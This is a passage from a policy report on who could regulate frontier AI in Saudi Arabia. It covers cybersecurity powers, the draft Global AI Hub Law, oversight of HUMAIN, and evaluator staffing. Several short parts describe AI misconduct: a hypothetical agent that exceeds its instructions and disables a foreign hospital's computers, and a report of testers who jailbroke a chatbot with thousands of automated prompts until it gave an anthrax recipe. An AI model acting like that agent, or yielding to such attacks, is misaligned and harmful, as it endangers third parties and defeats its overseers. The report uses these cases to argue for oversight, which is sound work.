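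The statute defines cybersecurity as the protection of networks, computers and data against hacking, disruption, modification, unauthorised access and unlawful use. Stealing a model's weights clearly falls within this definition. Article 10 requires "relevant agencies" to report any actual or potential breach promptly, supply documents and let the NCA inspect their systems. It does not define "relevant agencies" or set a deadline in hours.

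The NCA's enforcement powers were weak until Royal Decree M/117 strengthened them in December 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Saudi Arabia*. The decree, in the National Cybersecurity Authority's English text (2024), lets inspectors examine networks, computers and the data on them, take copies and seize equipment. The NCA can summon anyone for questioning about a violation, and withholding information from it is also a violation. A committee of at least three people, including a legal specialist, can issue a warning, suspend a service, revoke a licence or impose a fine of up to SAR 25 million. Violators have 60 days to appeal to the Administrative Court.

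In urgent cases, the governor can suspend a violator's network or computer system before the committee acts. The order takes effect when the violator receives it. The NCA must refer the case to the committee within three working days, and the committee then has ten working days to decide. If the committee misses the deadline, the violator can go to court, but the decree does not end the suspension automatically. A training run could therefore be offline for more than two weeks before anyone outside the NCA's leadership reviews the order.

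This power comes closer to halting a training run than any published power of another Saudi agency, but the governor can use it only if someone has committed a cybersecurity violation. A developer with excellent security could train a very dangerous model without committing one.

The power to copy data may worry foreign developers because inspectors could use it to copy a model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. Each copy would also create another opportunity for theft. The decree sets no special rules for handling copied weights.

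Public bodies are exempt from the penalties, although their employees can face disciplinary action. The decree does not define a public body, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers companies owned by the sovereign wealth fund. The emergency power has no such exemption, so the NCA could perhaps suspend a ministry's system even though it could not fine the ministry.

The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) is still working out how to use the decree. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on a table of violations and penalties, according to *NCA Launches Public Consultation on the “Cybersecurity Violations Classification and Corresponding Penalties” Document* (2026). Okaz described rules that would reward people who report violations with up to SAR 50,000 (about $13,000) or 1% of the fine, whichever is lower. A data centre engineer who reported a violation would risk a well-paid job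 for a fairly small sum. In September the NCA announced a round of inspection visits, but it is not known to have inspected an AI developer.

### Guidelines that might bind

In July 2026 the National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) published draft AI Cybersecurity Guidelines, with four parts on governance, defence, resilience and third-party risks. According to *NCA Launches Public Consultation on “AI Cybersecurity Guidelines”* (NCA, 2026), they are for every organisation in the kingdom that uses or plans to adopt AI, and they cover generative and agentic systems. The guidelines recommend safeguards for the data used to train and run models, and for the applications and interfaces built around them, according to DGA Group.

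The consultation closed on 5 August 2026. The NCA does not appear to have issued a final version, and there is no mention of one in the news items on its website up to mid-October.

Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Authority closes consultation on the draft AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) describes the draft's recommendations as non-binding. But a clause in Decree M/117 makes it a violation to disregard the NCA's standards, controls or "guidelines". The NCA will probably resolve this by marking each recommendation as optional, because fining companies for ignoring advice would discourage them from using AI. Until then, a cautious company's lawyers would treat the recommendations as more than advice.

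Companies already face binding security rules. The NCA's Essential Cybersecurity Controls apply to government bodies and to companies that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure. In December 2025 the NCA adopted controls for other private companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Authority adopted Non-CNI Private Sector Entities Cybersecurity Controls* (2025). An AI data centre should therefore be covered whether or not the NCA classifies it as critical.

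These rules mostly protect AI systems from attackers. Decree M/117 might also let the NCA regulate models that can attack other systems. It prohibits producing, using or providing access to any software "related to cybersecurity" in a way that breaks the NCA's standards, or without a licence where one is required. This could plausibly include a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in power station software. The NCA could set a standard for such models, require developers to test them and suspend those that failed.

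That would give Saudi Arabia a rule about what a model can do, without a new royal decree. The rule would cover only hacking, not a model's help with biological weapons or its attempts to deceive its developer. The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) has shown no sign of reading the clause this way. Its draft *Regulatory Framework for Licensing Cybersecurity Services, Products and Solutions* (2026) concerns the security industry's products, not general-purpose AI.

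### The Digital Government Authority

The cabinet created the Digital Government Authority in 2021 to set standards for online public services. The authority measures ministries' progress in an annual review called Qiyas, and its remit includes government cloud operations and digital procurement, according to DGA Group, an unrelated consultancy. In 2026 it consulted on rules that would require each government body to appoint a chief enterprise architect, responsible for making its computer systems work together.

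Its influence over AI developers comes mainly from government purchasing. It could, for example, tell ministries to buy only models that have passed certain tests. A developer that does not sell to the Saudi government could ignore it.

The table compares the three agencies' powers over an AI data centre or developer.

| Power | CST | NCA | Digital Government Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Telecoms companies; cloud providers must register | Cybersecurity services and sensitive security products | Some digital government services |
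| Demand information | From the companies it licenses or registers | From anyone, on cybersecurity | From government bodies |
| Inspect | Licensed and registered services | Networks, computers, data and documents; can seize and copy | Reviews of government bodies |
| Fine | Up to SAR 25 million | Up to SAR 25 million, except public bodies | None known |
| Suspend | A provider's licence | A violator's system, immediately in urgent cases | None known over private companies |

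### Where the powers overlap

The agencies overlap most on security breaches. If a cloud provider's poor security exposed personal data, CST could act because the company is a service provider, the NCA because the company broke security controls, and SDAIA because the data was personal. If each imposed its standard maximum fine, the total would be SAR 55 million (about $14.7 million), or around 1.5% of a $1 billion chip purchase.

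The agencies also publicise one another's rules. When the Council of Ministers approved the communications law, the NCA warned companies about the SAR 25 million fines, Saudi Gazette reported.

No Saudi agency has published a rule on the size of training runs, the results of dangerous-capability tests or companies' internal use of unreleased models. SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy would cover some of this, but it is not yet law.

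The agencies appear to have no public agreement dividing responsibility for AI, and no public dispute over it. The closest thing to a formal arrangement is in the NCA's statute, which puts the NCA in charge of how agencies share cybersecurity information. A test result showing that a model could help someone make a weapon might not count as cybersecurity information.

### The draft Global AI Hub Law

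The Communications, Space, and Technology Commission (CST) published the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month. CST said in its announcement, *CST Publishes a Public Consultation for the Global AI Hub Law* (2025), that the law would attract investment in data centres and AI. Despite its title, the draft does not regulate AI. O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA* that the term appears only in the title and that the text refers instead to "advanced technologies".

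The draft law's main idea is the "data embassy", a data centre that hosts a foreign organisation's data and services under a foreign country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). In 2017, Estonia agreed to set one up in Luxembourg to keep copies of its government records. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign law govern certain cloud services in Bahrain, with separate approval for each provider, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*.

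The Saudi draft would create three types of hub, each of which could be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one. The table draws on summaries by the law firms CMS (*Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, 2025), Al Tamimi & Company (*Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025) and Pinsent Masons (*Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
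|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government | A company approved for the purpose | An approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Who uses it | That government only | The company and its customers | The company's customers |
| What it needs | A treaty-like agreement between the two countries | The same, plus an agreement with the company | Approval of the company and of the foreign state whose law will apply |
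| Whose law applies | The foreign government's | The foreign government's | For customers' content, the law of the country where the customer is based or incorporated |
| What Saudi Arabia gives up | Most authority over the premises, staff and data | Potentially the same, but the wording is unclear | Jurisdiction over customers' content |
| After termination | Privileges last as long as the agreement provides | The same | Rules continue for at least 120 days |

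A private hub would work much like an embassy. Saudi officials could enter only for critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell, and the kingdom would promise to protect the hub's connections and resources. The foreign government would have to respect international law and avoid harming Saudi infrastructure.

In an extended hub, a foreign government would have to guarantee that a private company followed the relevant laws and international good practice on data protection, cybersecurity and running data centres. Al Tamimi & Company note that the provisions for private hubs would also apply unless the parties agreed otherwise, and that the private company's activities outside the hub would normally remain under Saudi law.

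Virtual hubs matter most for commercial AI because they would let an ordinary cloud company host customers from many countries. According to Pinsent Masons, the draft puts customer content under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the foreign state's courts and authorities. That content includes software and data, so it would almost certainly include a model's weights. Foreign courts could order the provider to preserve or hand over content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the courts' final orders.

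Under the draft law, Saudi Arabia could act against a virtual hub if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or any other state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if the kingdom no longer had diplomatic relations with the foreign country.

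The 120-day wind-down would give customers time to move their data, but a developer could also use it to keep training models. A cluster as large as HUMAIN's 2025 chip allocation could complete three training runs at California's threshold before the virtual hub's legal protections expired, unless Saudi Arabia used its power to act sooner.

### The draft's status

Saudi Arabia had apparently not adopted the law by early December 2026, more than a year and a half after the consultation. A CMS guide online in May 2026 listed it as unenacted. The last step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025) is the end of the consultation on 14 May 2025.

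The government has also not said who would administer the law. The draft refers to a "competent authority", which would keep a register of hubs, approve companies and monitor compliance. Pinsent Masons expected a new body, while CMS thought the cabinet might choose CST, SDAIA or another regulator.

One reason for the law may have weakened. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders had seen embassy status as a way for Saudi Arabia to get American chips despite export controls. The US government then dropped the rule that had threatened those plans and licensed chips to HUMAIN directly. But the law would still attract foreign governments and companies that want their own country's rules to cover their data, so the Saudi government could return to it.

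### A developer that answers to its home country

If an American developer rented a virtual hub near Riyadh to train a frontier model, American courts and agencies would have exclusive jurisdiction over its data and weights. Saudi Arabia could still regulate the provider's building and services, but SDAIA might be unable to demand the model's test results, even if the Responsible AI Policy had become law.

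The developer would still have to comply with California's SB 53, but the state has no inspectors in Riyadh, and no federal agency has a general power to stop a training run. A hub for American companies would thus extend American law to Saudi Arabia without filling these gaps. American officials can already regulate these companies at home, so the main legal change would be to reduce Saudi officials' power.

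A European developer would face stricter supervision. Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons suggested that a hub could let the EU's AI Act and data laws apply in Saudi Arabia without complex procedures. The European Commission could then ask for a model's evaluations, and it could expect help from the Saudi authorities if a court ordered the provider to hand over data.

The rule on where a customer is "incorporated" could let a developer choose its regulator. A large company could set up a subsidiary in a country without any AI law and make the subsidiary the hub's customer. The competent authority could refuse to approve that country, but the published summaries do not mention AI safety as a ground for refusal.

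Saudi Arabia could fix this in its agreements with foreign governments. An agreement for an extended hub could require the developer to report large training runs to both countries and share its safety tests with SDAIA. The draft allows such terms, and they might be easier to negotiate than a general law because each agreement would apply to only a few companies. For virtual hubs, the government could require providers to accept similar duties before it approves them.

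### A stolen model and an agent out of control

The table shows whom companies would have to tell under the current rules in two hypothetical incidents at the same Saudi data centre. In the first, thieves copy an American developer's unreleased frontier model from servers the developer rents from a Saudi cloud company. In the second, a software firm runs an AI agent there to look for flaws in its own products, but the agent exceeds its instructions and disables a German hospital's computers.

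| Body | Stolen model | Agent that harms a hospital abroad |
|---|---|---|
| NCA | Promptly, with no number of hours in the statute | No clear duty |
| SDAIA | Within 72 hours, if the theft exposes personal data and could harm people | None for private companies; its draft policy would make government bodies report immediately |
| CST | Without undue delay for serious breaches at cloud providers, under the original 2018 cloud rules | No known duty |

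The NCA would lead the response to the theft. Its inspectors could examine the servers and would pass any evidence of a crime to the police or another competent agency. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law sets out the offences and punishments, which are summarised in Mondaq's *Impact of Saudi Cybersecurity Laws on Businesses*. If the cloud company had broken the security controls, the NCA's governor could also order it to shut down the affected system, which would stop further theft but not recover the stolen copy.

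The developer might not have to tell California straight away, because SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The NCA may share information with foreign counterparts, but its statute does not require it to warn them that thieves have a dangerous model.

The hospital case is harder because Article 10 calls for organisations to report threats to their own cybersecurity, but the software firm's systems are working normally and the victim is in another country. The first Saudi official to hear about the attack might be a diplomat who got a call from the German government. Prosecutors would then have to decide who, if anyone, had committed a crime, given that nobody had told the agent to enter the hospital's network.

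The NCA could probably still find grounds to suspend this agent, since software that looks for security flaws is "related to cybersecurity". A flight-booking agent that caused similar damage would be harder to bring under the decree. The NCA would then need to find a breach of its controls, or the king or crown prince would have to intervene.

If the Global AI Hub Law were in force and the agent ran in a virtual hub, Saudi Arabia would have a clearer basis for action, because the draft expressly covers harm to "any other state". Its basis would be weaker in a private hub, where officials could not enter to stop an attack on a German hospital unless the attack also counted as an emergency under the agreement. Otherwise, they would have to either ask the foreign government to act or end the arrangement themselves.

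### Do several regulators check one another?

Several regulators can be safer than one. A developer with close ties to SDAIA would still have to deal with the NCA, whose board consists mainly of security officials with no duty to promote AI. If SDAIA overlooked a weakness in a data centre it had helped build, the NCA's inspectors might find it. Multiple agencies also make it harder for a company to hide a breach by persuading one official to keep quiet.

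Like SDAIA, the NCA does more than regulate. Under its statute, it must stimulate the cybersecurity industry and may set up companies or buy shares in them. But it has less reason than SDAIA to want a particular AI model released, and its members' main jobs are in defence, policing and intelligence. They would probably take seriously a model that could attack power stations. They might also want to use it, and no published rule would require them to tell civilian regulators about the model.

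The case against the current arrangement is that each agency is responsible for a different part of the problem and none for the AI model itself. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, several American agencies supervised parts of the insurer AIG, but none took responsibility for the danger its derivatives business posed to the wider financial system. Congress responded in 2010 by creating a council of regulators to look for such risks.

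The second argument is stronger for frontier AI. Overlapping powers work best when every agency is looking for the same problem, as with a data breach, but they do not help when no agency is required to look. CST could assume that the NCA had examined a new model, and the NCA could assume that SDAIA had, without either breaking a rule.

The government could fix part of this without a new law. The NCA's statute lets it form teams with staff from other public bodies and private companies, and Decree M/117 lets it bring in anyone it considers suitable to help with inspections. NCA inspectors could therefore visit a data centre with SDAIA engineers who understand large models. The inspectors would still need a cybersecurity reason for the visit and a way to know that a training run had begun.

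## HUMAIN and the question of who supervises it

HUMAIN is the first company that any Saudi regulator of frontier AI would have to supervise. It builds data centres, rents computing power to foreign developers, offers language models and invests in other AI companies. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, and as prime minister he leads the government whose agencies would supervise it.

### Owners and managers

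The crown prince launched HUMAIN, a company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), on 12 May 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025) reported that he would chair it. He was still chairman in September 2026, according to 刘's *沙特基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型* (2026), a Chinese business report. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco Digital, the national oil company's technology arm.

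On 1 November 2026 Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN, leaving PIF with 51%. Abdel Azim (2026) reproduces the owners' statement in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. Aramco is contributing SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. Both owners will oversee the company's growth plans, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026).

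Aramco probably wants the same things from HUMAIN as PIF does, so its stake is unlikely to restrain the company. PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, has chaired Aramco since 2019, and the state and PIF together own nearly all of Aramco's shares. PIF's and Aramco's stakes in HUMAIN add up to 100%, so it has no outside shareholder. G42, by contrast, has representatives of Microsoft and Silver Lake on its board.

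### What HUMAIN took over

HUMAIN got its main language model, ALLaM, from SDAIA, a regulator. SDAIA released ALLaM as a pilot chat app in May 2023 and built several later versions on Meta's Llama 2, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. HUMAIN took ownership of the name and the project when the company launched, but still works on the model with SDAIA.

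Accounts differ on who made ALLaM 34B, the version that HUMAIN put into its chatbot in August 2025. Middle East AI News credits HUMAIN, while *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a technical assessment, describes it as an SDAIA model that HUMAIN adopted. If the second account is right, SDAIA officials who inspected ALLaM would be reviewing their own agency's model.

The team behind the chatbot had more than 120 AI specialists, 35 of them with doctorates, Saudi Gazette reported. HUMAIN does not appear to have said how many came from SDAIA. At least one senior executive, Yaser Al-Onaizan, had led SDAIA's National Center for AI. A regulator can get answers more easily from a company that employs its former staff, but SDAIA may also have lost some of the people it would need to judge HUMAIN's models.

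In October 2025 PIF and Aramco announced a non-binding plan to move AI assets, capabilities and staff from both companies into HUMAIN. Their closing statement a year later does not list what Aramco transferred, so a supervisor would first need to establish which of Aramco's AI systems HUMAIN now runs.

### A Chinese-built model in preview

HUMAIN (2026) announced its newest model, humain-m3, on 3 September, having commissioned it from the Chinese lab MiniMax. According to the announcement as carried by GDN Online, the model has 428 billion parameters, and MiniMax trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. It had the highest average score of the models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks.

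Developers could use the model before its safety training was finished. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that HUMAIN plans to publish the weights after "safety alignment and fine-tuning". The early release probably added little danger, because the MiniMax model underneath was already open. But no adopted Saudi rule gives anyone outside HUMAIN a say in when the safety work is good enough, and the company could also release a more capable model before finishing its safety training.

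HUMAIN may soon offer what Amin, its chief executive, described as the world's largest open-weight model, with three trillion parameters. He said in November that it would be available in Saudi Arabia in December (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). Even if another developer built the model, HUMAIN would decide who can use its copy and with what safeguards.

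### Data centres and tenants

HUMAIN plans to build much more data centre capacity than the kingdom has now. All Saudi data centres together had 467 megawatts of capacity in early 2026, according to official figures cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The same article gives HUMAIN's target for 2030 as 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, but the owners' November statement gives 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity. The two figures may count different things.

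HUMAIN does not appear to have published how much capacity it has running. It was already serving some customers in August 2026, but the largest sites are unfinished:

- On the Red Sea coast, HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have begun the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- In Riyadh, HUMAIN is seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt site that could later double in size, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

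The company's loans also suggest that most of the capacity is still to come. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that a state lender, the National Infrastructure Fund, agreed in November to lend it up to $667 million. The smaller loan pays for chips using about 25 megawatts, while the larger one pays for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

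Foreign developers will use much of this capacity. HUMAIN has agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the next models of the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. At the chip-to-power ratios reported for HUMAIN's Nvidia expansion and for the Abu Dhabi campus, 50 megawatts would power 16,000 to 25,000 advanced chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, Cohere's share alone could reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for frontier training, in roughly 46 to 72 days.

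Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the European cloud company Nebius is the first customer for HUMAIN's campus at Neom, the development that includes Oxagon. Nebius rents computing power to others, so HUMAIN may not know who is training what on its own campus. The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) reports that HUMAIN will also host open-weight models from the American start-up Reflection AI, which may also buy computing power.

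HUMAIN has a financial interest in some of these companies too. It announced a $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, three months after the two companies announced plans for a Saudi data centre of more than 500 megawatts. Amin is also preparing a venture fund of at least $10 billion, which will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he said, according to Hancock. HUMAIN could add safety conditions to these investments, such as a duty to share test results, but the reported terms concern only bringing business to Saudi Arabia.

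### Where the chains of command meet

The table follows HUMAIN, its owners and the four main regulators upwards.

| Body | Who leads it | Who is above them |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN | Tareq Amin, chief executive | The crown prince, as chairman |
| PIF (51% of HUMAIN) | Yasir Al-Rumayyan, governor | The crown prince, as chairman |
| Aramco (49% of HUMAIN) | Amin Nasser, chief executive | A board that Al-Rumayyan has chaired |
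| SDAIA | Abdullah Alghamdi, president | The crown prince, as chairman |
| CST | A governor | A board that the communications minister has chaired; he answers to the crown prince as prime minister |
| Digital Government Authority | A governor | The same minister, as chairman |
| NCA | A governor | A chairman whom the king appoints; the NCA reports to the king |

The crown prince would therefore have to settle a dispute between Alghamdi and Amin over releasing a model, choosing between a safety warning and the schedule of a company he launched.

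CST's reporting line is longer, but CST is no more independent. In September 2026 the communications ministry signed a partnership with HUMAIN to develop AI infrastructure and explore investment opportunities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026). To penalise HUMAIN, CST officials would have to act against their own minister's partner.

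The NCA is formally the exception because it reports to the king rather than the prime minister. Its governor could suspend a HUMAIN system over a security violation without asking anyone responsible for HUMAIN. But the crown prince runs most of the government day to day, so the governor would probably want to know his view first.

The Saudi government does not clearly separate HUMAIN from public policy. Saudi Arabia's contact point submitted an entry on the company to the OECD's database of national AI policies. That entry, OECD's *HumAIn* (2026), calls the company a flagship of the country's economic strategy.

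In the UAE, control of an AI company and oversight of AI also overlap, but one level lower in government. Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, but his brother, the President, can overrule him and has no known post at the company. In Saudi Arabia, the conflict of interest lies with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and only the king outranks him.

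The Saudi arrangement is better in one respect. HUMAIN's profits belong to state-controlled owners, so the crown prince would not obviously lose his own money by halting a project, whereas Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly has a personal stake in G42. But the crown prince's political stake in HUMAIN may be just as strong, because he has made the company a central part of his plan for the economy after oil.

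### What restrains HUMAIN in practice

A web search found no HUMAIN safety framework of the kind California requires. This is weak evidence that none exists, since HUMAIN may keep its framework private or have published it somewhere obscure. G42, which is also tied to a Gulf state, published a safety framework in February 2025 without apparent commercial harm.

HUMAIN has published more about privacy. In Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier*, Al-Onaizan described full compliance with the Saudi PDPL as the core of the company's approach. That is also the law under which SDAIA has a record of penalising companies.

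Outsiders have limited information about ALLaM. According to Ismail (2025), in *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model*, HUMAIN has said that it will never publish the training data and that the model has "cultural and political safeguards". The company does not appear to have published a list of what those safeguards block. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* rated the model highly on safety, among other things, but tested it through HUMAIN's public chatbot. Testers using the chatbot see only the answers a user would see, so they cannot tell whether the model itself or a separate filter refused a request, or how easily further training would remove the refusals.

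HUMAIN's foreign partners could demand more of it than the public can. Some of its suppliers and tenants have their own safety policies, and their contracts with HUMAIN may well include security requirements. But none of those contracts appears to be public, and HUMAIN has no known equivalent of the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42.

The US government is probably the strongest outside restraint on HUMAIN, because the company's November 2025 chip licence carries security and reporting requirements and it will need more chips. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for the kind of access that G42 has. The MiniMax deal works against that goal. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents it as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China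 while courting American companies. American officials will therefore question HUMAIN, but mostly about who has access to its chips.

HUMAIN's lenders and shareholders have reason to monitor its construction and cash flow. The published accounts of the November loans mention no condition on what customers train. The National Infrastructure Fund belongs to a state development fund that the crown prince also chairs.

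A stock market listing would put HUMAIN under more outside scrutiny. Amin has said he wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no definite timetable. To list in New York, HUMAIN would have to publish audited accounts and describe serious business risks, and investors could sue if it misled them. They could not sue on those grounds over a dangerous model if HUMAIN had described its risks honestly.

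### Does state ownership amount to control?

A defender could argue that Saudi Arabia doesn't need a regulator for HUMAIN because the state already owns it. A regulator usually has to show that a company broke a rule, while a majority owner can dismiss the chief executive or cancel a project because it is worried, and the chairman can ask to see any test result the company holds. PIF already uses its power as an owner in financial matters. It has told its companies to rely less on state funding, according to an adviser quoted by Hancock, and HUMAIN is now looking for capital elsewhere. There is no public example of PIF delaying a model or a training run over safety.

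Owning HUMAIN also gives no right to its tenants' information. The crown prince could have HUMAIN cut the power to Cohere's servers, but to get Cohere's test results, HUMAIN would need a contract that required Cohere to share them. This is a serious limit, because the most capable models in HUMAIN's data centres are likely to belong to its tenants.

Other governments have kept regulators for companies they own. In 2016 the French state held about 85% of the electricity company EDF and could have ordered safety checks as its main shareholder. Instead, the independent nuclear safety authority made EDF shut five reactors to inspect their steel, during a winter when the country needed the power. The authority published its decision, so neighbouring countries could read what the problem was and what EDF had to do.

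Saudi ownership offers foreigners nothing comparable. A government in Europe or Asia would have no way to tell whether the crown prince had privately stopped a dangerous training run or let it finish. PIF and Aramco could change this without a new law by having HUMAIN admit outside evaluators, require its largest tenants to do the same, and let the evaluators publish their findings.

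## Technical staff for oversight in both countries

Anyone inspecting HUMAIN or the Abu Dhabi campus, for the state or an outside firm, would need skills that few people anywhere have. Both governments announce large numbers of people trained in AI, but most of them are learning to use AI tools. Far fewer build models, and even fewer have tested whether a model could cause serious harm.

### What the work involves

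Evaluating dangerous capabilities takes the most specialised staff. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, biologists write tasks whose answers are hard to find online, and engineers give the model the tools a real user would have. Together they judge how much more the model helps than a search engine would. They also have to attack the model's safeguards to find out whether a patient user could get around its refusals.

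Security auditing is closer to ordinary cybersecurity. Auditors try to break into the servers, check which employees can copy the model's weights, and look for unusually large data transfers out of the building. Banks and telecoms companies in both countries already employ people with similar skills.

Fewer people know how to read training logs and chip telemetry. A training log records how the model improves, which data the developer has used and when the developer saved a copy. Telemetry records each chip's activity and power use, so an inspector can check the developer's account against it. If it shows 20,000 chips working for 30 days at 10^15 operations a second each, they performed about 5 × 10^25 operations. A developer that declared only 10^25 would have to explain the other 4 × 10^25.

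Incident investigators need some of each of these skills. If an AI agent attacked an outside computer, they would have to preserve the agent's logs, reconstruct what it did and rerun the same model to see whether it repeated the behaviour. They would also have to arrive before the developer updated the model or deleted the records.

### Britain's institute as a measure

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and that separate teams handle policy and operations.

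*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes how four experts at the British institute tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In another test, the institute measured how quickly models could complete a 32-step attack on a company network, which takes a skilled person about 20 hours.

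The British government has backed the institute with £360 million (about $480 million), while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. Smaller institutes spend much less. Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*.

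Even the British institute does not do everything a regulator would need. The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, so they have little opportunity to practise reading training logs. They also depend on companies' goodwill for access to models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. A Gulf government that hired excellent evaluators could have the same problem if no law gave them access.

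Money should not be an obstacle to hiring technical staff in the Gulf. The British institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and some of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. That salary leaves roughly £89,000 after income tax and national insurance. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia taxes salaries, so a Gulf testing body could match that take-home pay with a salary of about $120,000.

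Fifty evaluators paid $195,000 each would cost about $10 million a year. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, which Alexander puts at $10 billion to $20 billion or more. Competing with AI developers for staff would be harder. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finds that Emirati salaries already compete with Silicon Valley's.

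### What the training totals count

Most of the largest training totals come from programmes for the general public. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA launched "One Million Saudis in AI" in late 2024 and passed its target within a year, according to Alexander. In October, The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026) reported that a programme called AiNative will teach AI skills to citizens, residents and government employees in Abu Dhabi.

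The UAE also has more than 50 chief AI officers in public bodies, 22 of them appointed by Dubai's crown prince. Ray and colleagues found that the officers' authority varies. Their main job is to promote AI use and manage its risks within their own organisations, so they would be more useful as an inspector's contacts than as inspectors.

The table sorts the main totals by the kind of work they prepare people for or describe.

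| Country | Total | Who it mostly covers |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 80,000 federal employees to train in agentic AI | AI users |
| UAE | 100,000 coders whom the government hopes to attract | Software developers, many outside AI |
| UAE | Over 50 chief AI officers | Managers |
| UAE | Over 100 faculty at MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university | AI researchers, a few with published safety evaluations |
| Saudi Arabia | Over 1 million people trained by late 2025 | AI users |
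| Saudi Arabia | 3 million people whom Microsoft aims to train by 2030 | AI users |
| Saudi Arabia | 20,000 data and AI specialists by 2030, a national target | Data specialists and AI engineers |
| Saudi Arabia | Over 120 specialists on HUMAIN's chatbot team in 2025 | AI engineers |
| Britain | Over 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute | Safety evaluators and researchers |

SDAIA's national strategy includes the target of 20,000 specialists, and SDAIA's academy teaches data science and AI engineering to help meet it. This target is much closer to what a regulator needs than the million is, but an analyst who cleans a hospital's records or an engineer who trains language models could count towards it, and neither would necessarily know how to tell whether a developer's test was too easy.

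Even so, a large pool of engineers would help. If one in 200 of those specialists learned to evaluate dangerous capabilities, Saudi Arabia would have 100 evaluators, about as many as the British institute has on its technical staff. An experienced machine-learning engineer could probably learn to run existing tests within months. Designing new tests takes longer to learn and requires experts in fields such as virology, whom an AI academy does not train.

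### Who employs the experts

Most people in the Gulf who understand large models work for organisations that build them. In Abu Dhabi, TII employs the Falcon researchers, and G42 has engineers across several subsidiaries. G42's 2025 safety framework calls for testing whether its most capable models could help with biological attacks or hacking, but G42's own employees review the results.

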